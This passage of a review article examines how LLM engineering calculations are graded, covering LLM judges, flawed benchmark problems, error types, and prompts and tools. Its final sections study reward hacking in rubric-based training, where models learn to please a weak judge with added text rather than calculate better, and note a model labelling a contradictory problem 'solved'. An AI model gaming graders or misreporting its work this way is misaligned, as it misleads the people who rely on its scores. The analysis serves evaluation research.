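Both judges preferred the Gemini model, but the gap was smaller when the Qwen judge was grading. This could be favouritism, but the Qwen judge could also have been worse at telling good solutions from bad ones, or its scores could have been squeezed against one end of the scale. Under EngJudge, the Qwen judge gave the Gemini model a larger relative advantage, at 2.3 times the other model's score, compared with 1.7 times from the other judge. Human scores for the same solutions would settle whether the Qwen judge showed favouritism.

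### Faulty problems

A perfect judge would still give bad grades if the problem or the reference solution were wrong. Zheng and colleagues extracted their problems from a textbook, and the extraction introduced errors. For example, the software misread β as 3 and treated the equation number in "Eq. (6-85)" as two given values, 6 and 85.

Automated checks removed many of these problems, but human reviewers then rejected 770 of the remaining 1,930. The most common reasons were ambiguous wording (30%) and missing data (28%). Another 20%, about 150 problems, had incorrect reference solutions. A judge using one of those references would tend to penalize correct solutions and reward any that made the same mistake.

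The less carefully checked set of 810 problems shows the effect of such faults. All six models in the comparison scored 1.6 to 6.6 points lower on it than on the final set of 420. Their ranking also changed, with GPT-5.1 second on the final set but fourth on the larger one, behind GLM-5.

The faulty problems affect scores more than these differences show, because the sets overlap. If the larger set contains all 420 checked problems and GPT-5.1 scored the same on them both times, it must have averaged about 14 points lower on the other 390.

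Scores on the larger set fell in the way one would expect from missing or garbled data. GPT-5.2's average score was 0.12 points lower for parameter identification and 0.08 lower for unit consistency, compared with 0.06 lower for formula selection and only 0.02 lower for plausibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Some of those 390 problems may just have been harder, but that should have lowered the scores for choosing formulas at least as much as the scores for reading data. A low score for units can therefore be partly the fault of whoever wrote the problem.

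A rubric should also allow for a solver who notices that the problem is faulty. If a pipe problem leaves out the bore, the best response is to point this out and perhaps give a result for an assumed bore. TPS-CalcBench's criteria have no obvious place for such a response, and a judge that follows them literally could give it a low score for parameters and accuracy.

### Judge replies that stop too early

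Criterion scores also went missing for models other than GPT-5.2 when the judge's reply hit its length limit. Across the six models for which Zheng and colleagues give figures, this happened to 910 of the 2,320 scored solutions (39%).

The losses affected 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's scored solutions but only 22% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's. The judge probably writes longer replies for long or complicated solutions. If so, the average criterion scores are weighted towards simpler solutions, and a comparison of two models on units or plausibility could rest on different problems for each model. The lists of major errors are also empty in many of the cut-off replies, even where the overall score is low, so counts of error types based on these lists are too low.

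Other solutions have no score. The judge scored GPT-5.1 on only 340 of the 420 problems, partly because the model sometimes gave no usable answer. GPT-5.1 averaged 82.2 on those, ahead of GLM-5's 79.8 on all 420. If GPT-5.1 had averaged less than about 70 on the other 80, it would have fallen behind GLM-5.

This problem is easier to fix than the others in this section. The designers could raise the length limit, have the judge write its scores before its reasons, or use a separate call for each criterion, as EngJudge does for each stage.

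### What a grader should report

These studies suggest a short list of figures that anyone publishing rubric scores should provide:

- the agreement and bias for each criterion, with the spread of scores in the sample
- the agreement between at least two engineers who scored the same solutions before seeing the judge's scores
- the share of planted errors that the judge caught, separately for each kind of error
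- the false alarms on the same solutions without the planted errors
- the number of solutions with missing or incomplete scores

A grader can agree with engineers' overall verdicts without checking the working. In Gull and colleagues' study, whether the final answer was right almost completely predicted whether the engineers called the reasoning sound, so a grader that looked only at the answer would have agreed with them very well. It would be much harder for such a grader to match the engineers if they scored each criterion or step separately.

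A user can convert a detection rate into the risk that an approved solution still contains an error. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of every 100 solutions with correct answers contain a misstated rule, and that the judge catches a third of them without any false alarms. It passes about 97 solutions, and between 6 and 7 of those still contain the error, so its approval lowers the risk only from 10% to about 7%. For one-digit slips, Grok 4.6's detection rate of 52 in 60 would lower the same 10% starting risk to about 1.5%. A single kappa for the whole rubric would not show this difference.

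Each criterion should have its own planted error. In the water-pipe solution, a tester could omit a unit conversion and write L/D = 100/50 = 2 to test the units check. For the regime check, the tester could state that flow is laminar above a Reynolds number of 4,000 and leave the rest of the solution unchanged. For plausibility, the tester could add a remark that a friction factor of 0.9 is normal for a smooth pipe. Zheng and colleagues could run this test on TPS-CalcBench with a few hundred extra calls to the judge. It would show whether a kappa of 0.80 on units means that the judge detects a missing conversion.

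## Which errors do these checks find in current models?

On standard engineering problems, current models make few mistakes that change the answer, and most of those are calculation errors. In the most recent large study, the October 2026 version of EngTrace, Gull and colleagues gave 2,250 problems to eleven models. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Final-answer score | Templates with all 15 problems solved | Right answers with flagged arithmetic | Calculations checked per response |
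|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 90% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 87% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 72% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.942 | 73% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 51% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 31% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

Even the weaker models can do nearly every kind of calculation in the benchmark, but not reliably. Each of the 150 templates has 15 problems, and no model failed all 15 on more than five templates. Longer derivations give models more chances to go wrong. For example, gpt-oss-20b scored zero on 6% of the problems with one milestone and 25% of those with six or more.

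Part of the difference in flagged arithmetic comes from how much arithmetic a model writes down. Qwen3 displayed about three times as many calculations as DeepSeek, so the program had more to flag. But Gemma displayed as many as DeepSeek and still had flags in 9.9% of its right answers, compared with DeepSeek's 0.6%, so Gemma's written arithmetic seems less reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 almost ties with DeepSeek on final answers, but an engineer reusing an intermediate value would have more reason to recalculate Claude's.

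### What engineers found in wrong answers

Three engineers read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. They went through a list of six kinds of error, from the most fundamental to the least, and stopped at the first one that applied. A solution with both a wrong formula and an arithmetic slip therefore counted only as a formula error. The table shows the majority verdicts.

| Error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b | Total |
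|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value or equation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Wrong formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Unit or dimension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 | 87 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Calculation slips account for 87 of the 137 wrong answers (64%), and the first three rows, which are errors of physics or method, account for 39 (28%). However, 57 of the 87 slips came from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma, which ran without a reasoning phase, their providers' default. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 0.852 to 0.969 and Gemma's from 0.872 to 0.942, so reasoning would probably prevent many of those slips.

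Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-20b, which do reason by default, had a much more even split, with 30 slips and 23 errors of physics or method between them. However, 18 of those 23 errors came from gpt-oss-20b, a small model. Errors of physics or method made up 8% of the engineers' readings on easy problems but about a third on intermediate and advanced ones.

The top five models made few errors to diagnose, losing 231 points over 11,250 responses. They lost 71 of these points for responses with no readable answer, 34 for partly correct answers and 126 for wrong answers. Of the wrong answers, 38 were within 0.2% of the correct value and failed only because the question prescribed the number of digits.

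### Errors in hypersonic calculations

Zheng and colleagues found a different mix of errors in TPS-CalcBench, published in April 2026. They tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. An LLM judge tagged the major errors in each solution. The largest category was choosing the wrong formula, which accounted for about 18% of the tags. Invented physics, which the paper calls hallucination, accounted for about 14%, and missing derivations and material from the wrong field for about 9% each. The paper doesn't break down the other half. These shares are rough because many of the judge's replies ended before the list of errors.

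The 18% comes from tags that also cover solutions with wrong answers, so it doesn't establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that many numerically close answers rest on the wrong equation.

All seven models with published criterion scores scored lowest on justifying assumptions, from 1.63 out of 2 for GPT-5.2 down to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The standard prompt asked for solution steps, SI units and a clearly marked answer, but the paper doesn't mention asking models to state their assumptions, so low scores may partly reflect the instructions.

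On some topics, models scored far below their overall averages. GPT-5.2 averaged 93.1 on Newtonian theory, a simple way to estimate pressure on a hypersonic vehicle, but only 12.0 on viscous interaction. At hypersonic speeds, the slow layer of air next to the surface becomes hot and thick enough to push the outer flow away, which changes the pressure on the vehicle and in turn the layer itself. The benchmark has only 30 problems on this topic, but if the judge scored all of them, they account for about half of the points GPT-5.2 lost. Similarly, GLM-5 averaged 94.6 on chemical equilibrium but only 10.0 on nonequilibrium flow, where the air moves too fast for its chemical reactions to reach equilibrium.

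The paper's explanation is that specialist topics like these are rare in training data. That is plausible but untested, and a fault shared by the 30 problems or their reference solutions would produce the same results. It would be worth having an engineer read all 30.

### A heat shield treated as soil

One task concerned a surface that releases gas into the hot air flowing past it, as some heat shields do. The solver had to draw a small control volume at the wall and show that the mass coming through the wall equals the mass entering the flow:

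ρv = ṁ

Here ρ is the density of the gas at the wall, v is its speed away from the wall, and ṁ is the mass flow per unit area. GPT-5.2 derived this correctly and scored 100.

Claude Opus 4.5 treated "injection" as fuel injection and used a formula for flow through the holes of an injector plate, ṁ = CA√(2ρΔp), where C is a discharge coefficient, A the area of the hole and Δp the pressure difference. Its answer scored 20. GLM-5 treated the porous wall as soil, referring to the "soil foundation", and applied Darcy's law, which engineers use for groundwater. The judge gave its answer zero on every criterion.

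Zheng and colleagues count both answers as hallucinations, although both formulas are real. Darcy's law can even describe gas seeping through a porous heat shield, but it relates the gas's speed to the pressure gradient inside the wall, whereas the task was to balance mass at the surface. The 14% for invented physics therefore includes real formulas from other fields, so the share of invented formulas must be lower.

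A units check would have caught only one of these two errors. The injector formula gives kilograms per second, while the boundary condition needs kilograms per second per square metre. Darcy's law gives a speed in metres per second, which is the correct unit for v, so to reject it a grader has to check whether the formula answers the question.

GLM-5 scored 100 on the Mach number proof, and GPT-5.2 scored 20. A model's average score is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will recognise the situation in a particular problem.

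### EngJudge's pilot counts

Before designing EngJudge, Wasiq and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash solve problems in three subjects. An LLM judge sorted the errors into categories, and the researchers then inspected them by hand.

| Subject | Arithmetic errors | Other frequent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 49 | Wrong formula (31), wrong boundary conditions (31) |
| Heat and mass transfer | 45 | Wrong or unjustified assumptions (31) |
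| Mechanics of materials | 80 | Misused stress formulas (44), misread geometry (36) |

Arithmetic errors are the largest category in every subject, partly because the other errors are split among several categories. In fluid mechanics, errors in formulas and boundary conditions together outnumber arithmetic errors 62 to 49. In heat transfer, the common assumption error was a regime error, in which the model confused steady conditions with changing ones.

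The arithmetic counts may also include numbers that the judge tagged as wrong only because the formula before them was wrong. The engineers in EngTrace avoided this by recording only the most fundamental error. The paper doesn't give the number of problems in the pilot, so the counts can't be turned into error rates.

Misreading the diagram also caused more than half of the errors on topics such as buoyancy, torsion and bending. EngTrace and TPS-CalcBench give models only text, so they can't detect this kind of error.

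In later results under EngJudge, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 2.74 out of 10 for algebra, while its scores for the early stages stayed above 5.4. These results seem to suggest calculation errors as well, but the scores include deductions passed on from earlier stages, so much of the drop could come from wrong assumptions and equations.

### How tools and prompts change the results

Zheng and colleagues tested whether arithmetic was the problem by giving the model a Python interpreter. They also tried a one-page sheet of 20 common formulas.

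| Model | Help | Gain in process score | Answers within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | – | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Calculator | +2.1 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Formula sheet | +2.3 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | – | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calculator | +2.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula sheet | +5.0 | 40.5% |

Perfect arithmetic could have added only 1.2 points to GPT-5.2's score for calculation accuracy, because the rubric gives that criterion 15 points out of 100 and the model already averaged 1.84 out of 2 on it. This limits how well the calculator's small gains of 2 to 3 points support the paper's conclusion that arithmetic explains little of what the models get wrong.

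The share of accurate answers is a fairer measure. By that measure, the calculator helped GPT-5.2 more than the formula sheet did, but the sheet helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weaker model, more. The differences between calculator and sheet amount to about ten problems out of 420, so they could be due to chance, but they fit the EngTrace results, in which the weakest model made the most errors of physics or method.

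Gull and colleagues ran similar tests on a subset of their problems. Giving models the governing equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.8 points out of 100 but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini. Although GPT-5.4 mini's wrong answers were mostly calculation slips, an optional Python interpreter didn't help it either, probably because it used the interpreter on only 18% of the problems. Turning on its reasoning raised its score on the same problems by 10 points.

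Tools can make a much larger difference. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, presented at ICML in 2026, reproduced four benchmarks, including the materials science benchmark MatSciBench. Without tools, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on MatSciBench fell from 74% to 38%. Across the benchmarks, changes to the prompt shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the same change could raise accuracy on one type of task and lower it on another.

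The length limit can also change a model's ranking. GLM-5.3 came seventh in EngTrace because 99 of its responses were still empty when they reached the limit. Among responses that contained an answer, it came first. Error counts therefore depend on the prompt, tools and length limit, and a study that doesn't report these is hard to compare with others.

### Why the studies disagree about wrong physics

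Zheng and colleagues classified 9.5% to 14.3% of solutions, depending on the model, as right answers with poor working, which they describe as "physically unjustified reasoning". In EngTrace, by contrast, 175 of the 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers were calculation slips, so almost none involved wrong physics.

Much of this conflict probably arises because TPS-CalcBench defines poor working as a process score under 70. A correct solution without commentary or a clear layout scores only 75, so losing another half mark, for example for units, makes it count as poor. A solution whose only fault is the wrong formula does not count as poor.

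In the published averages, the criteria for assumptions, interpretation and presentation account for 30% to 34% of the points lost by each of the seven models, which suggests that missing commentary matters a good deal. These averages cover all solutions with criterion scores, so the share could be different among solutions with correct answers.

TPS-CalcBench also counts answers up to 10% off as right. More than a third of GPT-5.2's right answers were between 1% and 10% off, and EngTrace would have marked nearly all such answers wrong. Some of the poor working may therefore be ordinary arithmetic errors.

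The two studies also differ in what counts as a fault. EngTrace's engineers labelled the steps a model wrote. If the model never checks the regime, they may have no wrong step to label, whereas a grader using a rubric can deduct marks for the omission.

The problems themselves explain some of the rest. EngTrace uses examination-style problems. Some of them, such as those on gas viscosity and storm water, supply the formula, so a solver can hardly choose the wrong one. TPS-CalcBench takes its problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flow, and the solver usually has to choose the formula.

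In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave the same models 52 standard mechanics problems and 25 that combine two regimes, such as elastic and plastic bending. Claude Sonnet 5 solved at least 45 of the standard problems but only 13 of the 25 others. The wrong answers of models in the middle of the ranking came mostly from applying recognisable textbook shortcuts where they don't hold. The results show that a model can look almost free of physics errors on one set of problems and make many on another. They don't measure how often models reach a right answer through bad physics, because Yang and Wang chose problems in which a shortcut gives a wrong answer.

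Differences between the models are a weaker explanation. The engineers labelled responses from Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these are older than the leading models in TPS-CalcBench, so they should have made more physics errors, not fewer. The lost error tags can't explain the conflict. They distort the 18% and 14% figures, but the category for poor working depends only on the overall score, which the judge returned even when its reply was cut short.

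The 9.5% to 14.3% is therefore best read as the share of acceptable answers with incomplete or faulty working of any kind. Zheng and colleagues have the criterion scores for about 60% of the solutions, and could find out how much of this share is wrong physics by counting the solutions in it that scored 0 for formula selection.

### How common are errors of unit, regime and magnitude?

Unit drift looks rare in current models. In EngTrace, the engineers classified the error as a unit error in only 1 of 411 readings of wrong answers. The benchmark's lenient rule on units may have kept some unit errors out of this sample, but probably few, since stricter scoring hardly changed the results. In TPS-CalcBench, six of the seven models averaged at least 1.70 out of 2 for unit consistency. Some models are exceptions, as Atta-Duncan found with Mistral Small 4. Nobody has counted conversion errors that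 occur midway through a derivation and later cancel out.

Wrong regimes are harder to count because none of the three benchmarks reports them separately. In EngTrace, they would fall under wrong setup or wrong formula, which together make up 27% of the readings, so they account for at most that share of those wrong answers. Models often choose the wrong regime when a problem is designed to cross a boundary between regimes, as in the study by Ran and colleagues and in Yang and Wang's 25 combined problems. The strongest models now solve most of these problems. Seven of the 14 models that Yang and Wang tested solved at least 22 of the 25.

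Implausible magnitudes are essentially unmeasured in ordinary solutions. EngTrace has no category for them, and TPS-CalcBench has one but gives no share for it. The closest evidence comes from problems that describe something impossible. In one of Yang and Wang's examples, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. The models responded in four ways:

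- GPT-6 Astra reported that the problem could not be solved.
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and marked the problem "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation.

Of 30 such problems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. The newest models are clearly better at this, but the improvement is uneven. In Yang and Wang's study of beams loaded beyond collapse, Gemini 4 Argon rejected only 3 of 20 impossible beams, accepted 2 and gave no answer for the other 15, mostly because it ran out of time.

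Models do much better when checking is their only task. Claude Opus 5 accepted nearly all of the overloaded beams when it had to give a full solution. When Yang and Wang gave it a new set of designs and asked only whether the stated load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of calculations in medical physics, also tests models as checkers. With the full worksheet, Gemini 4 Argon flagged all 150 planted errors, GPT-6 Luna flagged 135, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 149 and raised false alarms on 3 of 150 correct worksheets. With only the result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still flagged 148 errors, but it raised 16 false alarms and could correct only 125 errors, down from 147 with the full worksheet.

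## Does a higher rubric score mean a better calculation?

A model can gain points on a rubric by calculating better or by writing more of what the judge looks for. The difference matters when developers use the rubric to improve a model, by putting its checks in the prompt, supplying formulas or training on the scores. Supplying formulas seems to improve some calculations. A prompt built on the criteria mostly changes how the model presents its work. Training on rubric scores has improved the work in some studies and made it worse in others.

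### A prompt that follows the rubric

Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt that takes the model through seven steps:

1. State the flow regime and check that it is within the range of every formula you plan to use.
2. Name the governing equations and justify why they apply.
3. List the given values with their units, and point out anything missing or ambiguous.
4. Check the dimensions before substituting any values.
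5. Calculate, showing intermediate results with units.
6. Compare the result with physical limits and the expected order of magnitude.
7. Explain what the result means physically and why it matters to an engineer.

If the model can't complete a step, it has to say so and describe the information it would need. The steps closely follow the rubric's first seven criteria.

With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's process score rose by 7.2 points. The table shows its average scores out of 2 and how many points each change adds to the total under the rubric's weights.

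| Criterion | Standard prompt | Seven-step prompt | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | 1.62 | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| Parameter identification | 1.78 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| Unit consistency | 1.71 | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| Calculation accuracy | 1.55 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Physical plausibility | 1.41 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| Assumption justification | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Result interpretation | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
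| Presentation clarity | 1.74 | 1.81 | 0.35 |

These changes add up to about 6.8 points, and 5.3 of them come from plausibility, assumptions and interpretation. The reported gain is slightly larger, probably because the total also includes solutions without criterion scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 6.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash Preview gained 10.8, again mostly from those three criteria.

The formula selection score has the largest weight in the rubric but hardly changed for any of the three models. Zheng and colleagues explain that a prompt can't supply a formula the model hasn't learned.

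### Easier to review, or written for the judge?

The rise in the assumptions score probably does help a reviewer. If a solver writes "assuming a smooth pipe", an engineer with a corroded pipe can see that the result doesn't apply. The instruction to report missing information also helps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that when a model starts refusing problems on some topic, the refusals indicate a gap in its knowledge.

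The 0.33 rise in the plausibility score is harder to believe. The formulas and arithmetic barely improved, so the values being judged for plausibility can't have changed much. If a sanity check had led the model to find and correct its mistakes, the accuracy score should have risen too. More likely, the judge gave credit for a written remark that the result looked reasonable.

Both readings can be true of one solution. The solution that assumed a friction factor of 0.02 for the water pipe scored 85, with no points for assumptions. If the solver adds that the flow is turbulent and the pipe smooth, and the judge accepts this as a full justification, the score rises to 90. The pressure drop is still 44.9 kPa, and nobody has calculated the Reynolds number. The engineer now knows what to check, but the calculation hasn't improved.

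### Supplying formulas and training on them

Zheng and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the models' choice of formula. The first was to retrieve equations from their knowledge base and put them in the prompt. Process scores rose by 2.4 points for GPT-5.2, 7.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.6 for MiniMax-M2.5, and three other models had gains between 2.4 and 15.6 points. The judge also tagged 38% to 71% fewer errors as invented physics.

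However, one of the three sources for the knowledge base is the textbook that the problems came from. The test is therefore like an open-book exam with questions taken from the book, whereas an engineer's problem may need a formula that isn't in it.

The second method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. For each training problem, the researchers wrote up to three variants. Some moved the same situation into a neighbouring regime, some resembled a typical use of one formula but needed another, and some required the solver to say that the usual formula didn't apply. Every example included a formula-selection score and the reason for it. To keep the test fair, the researchers never split problems from the same textbook chapter between the training and test sets.

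Claude Sonnet 4.5's reported score rose by 9.7 points overall and by 28.2 points on viscous interaction, one of its weakest topics. Its formula-selection score rose by 0.26 overall, which accounts for 2.6 of the 9.7 points. The paper doesn't break down the rest. Some of it could be real improvement from better formulas, since the right equation also makes the values more accurate and plausible.

The overall figure doesn't fit the scores for the eight topics, though. Weighted by each topic's number of problems in the benchmark, the topic scores average 65.3 before fine-tuning and 73.3 after, a gain of 8 points. The published overall scores are 71.8 and 81.5, and no single set of topic weights produces both.

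The paper describes these results as scores on a test portion of the benchmark, but the overall "before" scores are almost identical to the models' scores on all 420 problems. If the "after" scores come from fewer problems, some of the gain, including the gain from retrieval, could be due to the choice of problems.

With the prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning together, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a process score of 88.7, just above GPT-5.2's 87.9 without any help. Zheng and colleagues conclude that organisations could use mid-tier models at "near-frontier quality". The paper doesn't provide enough evidence for that, because it reports only process scores for these experiments. Without help, GPT-5.2 gave accurate answers far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper doesn't show whether the combined methods closed that gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did give more accurate answers with the one-page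 formula sheet, so supplying formulas probably helps it calculate.

Zheng and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to other problems, because they designed all three methods around failures they had found on this benchmark. They also note that the judge may behave differently on longer, more structured answers.

### What happened in EngTrace's open-book test

Gull and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a final-answer check and a milestone count that rely much less on a judge. They added the governing equations to each of 405 questions, one equation per line, without constants or data tables. In a separate experiment on 450 problems, they turned on GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers in which the program flagged an arithmetic error.

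| Model and change | Final-answer score | Change in milestone coverage | Flagged arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, equations | 0.810 → 0.878 | +0.068 | 16.5% → 17.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, equations | 0.853 → 0.837 | +0.032 | 12.3% → 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, equations | 0.980 → 0.989 | +0.028 | 14.6% → 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 0.862 → 0.964 | +0.057 | 12.5% → 6.7% |

The weakest of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, gained accuracy partly by giving fewer empty responses. Its gain was 0.068 overall, but 0.044 on the 388 problems it answered both times.

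All three models stated more of the reference solution's intermediate values, probably because the equations prompted them to write those values down. GPT-5.4 mini's answers did not improve, however, and more of its arithmetic was flagged. Its derivations became more complete, which helps a reviewer, but no more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 had almost no room to improve its answers, so its result is less informative.

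When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its answers improved, its coverage rose and its arithmetic errors roughly halved. Together, these changes are much better evidence of improvement than a rise in coverage alone.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers can also train a model directly on rubric scores through reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which the reward is a weighted combination of criteria written for each question. Checking only the final answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

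The most encouraging results come from mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* compares two copies of a small model, one trained with rewards for correct answers and the other with rewards for its score on a rubric written for each problem. Each copy made 1,024 attempts at every problem in a 2024 competition. The copy trained with the rubric produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other copy.

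Unexplained jumps to the right answer fell from 175 to 50. Uses of an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. This error is the closest mathematical equivalent of using a formula without checking its regime. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed working. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged the final solutions, but a comparison with human markers showed no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

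Results in science and medicine are more worrying. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rubrics for questions in both fields, using either a weak or a strong LLM judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger judges. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Among the criteria newly credited by the weak judge on medical questions, the share that all three panel judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

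Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel used the rubric to compare medical answers, on 85.8% of questions it preferred the answer from the model trained with that judge. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

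Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are partly to blame, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and less than 9% depended on avoiding or checking for faults. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't retrain the model with different rubric weights.

Other studies found the same pattern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised coverage of required content by 5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the score fell systematically as the total rose, in science as well as in medicine and chat.

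TPS-CalcBench's rubric should be harder to exploit than these, because 75% of its weight is for correct formulas, inputs, units, arithmetic and values. But this only helps if the judge notices errors. The LLM judges in EngTrace's planted-defect test caught at most about a third of the misstated rules, so a model trained on such a judge's scores would usually not lose marks for misstating a rule. Two-part criteria are another weak point. The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training most often erred by accepting an answer that met only one part. A judge could easily make this mistake with "states and justifies the key assumptions".

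The closest test of engineering checks as rewards comes from physics. *Physics-R1* (2026) trained versions of a model that reads diagrams. One version was rewarded only for correct answers, and another was also rewarded for answer format, consistent units, valid equations and respect for conservation laws. On a multiple-choice test, the untrained model scored 73.7%, the answer-only version 78.0% and the version with all the extra rewards 78.3%. The extra rewards therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, though they may have improved the working, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

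### How to tell the difference

Zheng and colleagues could first report the final-answer accuracy of the solutions they already have. If the seven-step prompt raised the process score by 7 points but left final-answer accuracy unchanged, most of the gain would be in presentation.

They could also add to the old solutions a paragraph of generic assumptions and a remark that the result looks reasonable, without changing the calculations. If the judge's scores rose by nearly as much as they did with the seven-step prompt, the judge would be rewarding the added text.

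Planting errors in solutions would show whether the new format hides them. A tester could use the laminar formula in the water-pipe solution, then write that solution once as plain working and once under the seven headings, with a confident statement that the regime is correct. If a judge caught the error less often in the second version, it would be giving the statement too much credit.

Testing whether the working is easier to review requires engineers who had no part in designing the rubric. They could look for errors in both kinds of solution without knowing the judge's scores, while the researchers record how many errors they find and how long they take. The researchers could also ask them which solution they would rather use, without showing them the rubric, because that comparison exposed the problem in medicine.

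Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the model's answers to questions unlike those in its training. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign that the model is learning to score well with the training judge rather than to answer better. The second judge should come from another family because, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training reward detected less of the damage to the model's answers.

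In engineering, the new problems should come from a different textbook and have computed answers. EngTrace's templates could supply them. If a model trained on TPS-CalcBench's rubric also got more of those answers right and made fewer arithmetic errors, that would be good evidence that it had learned to calculate better.
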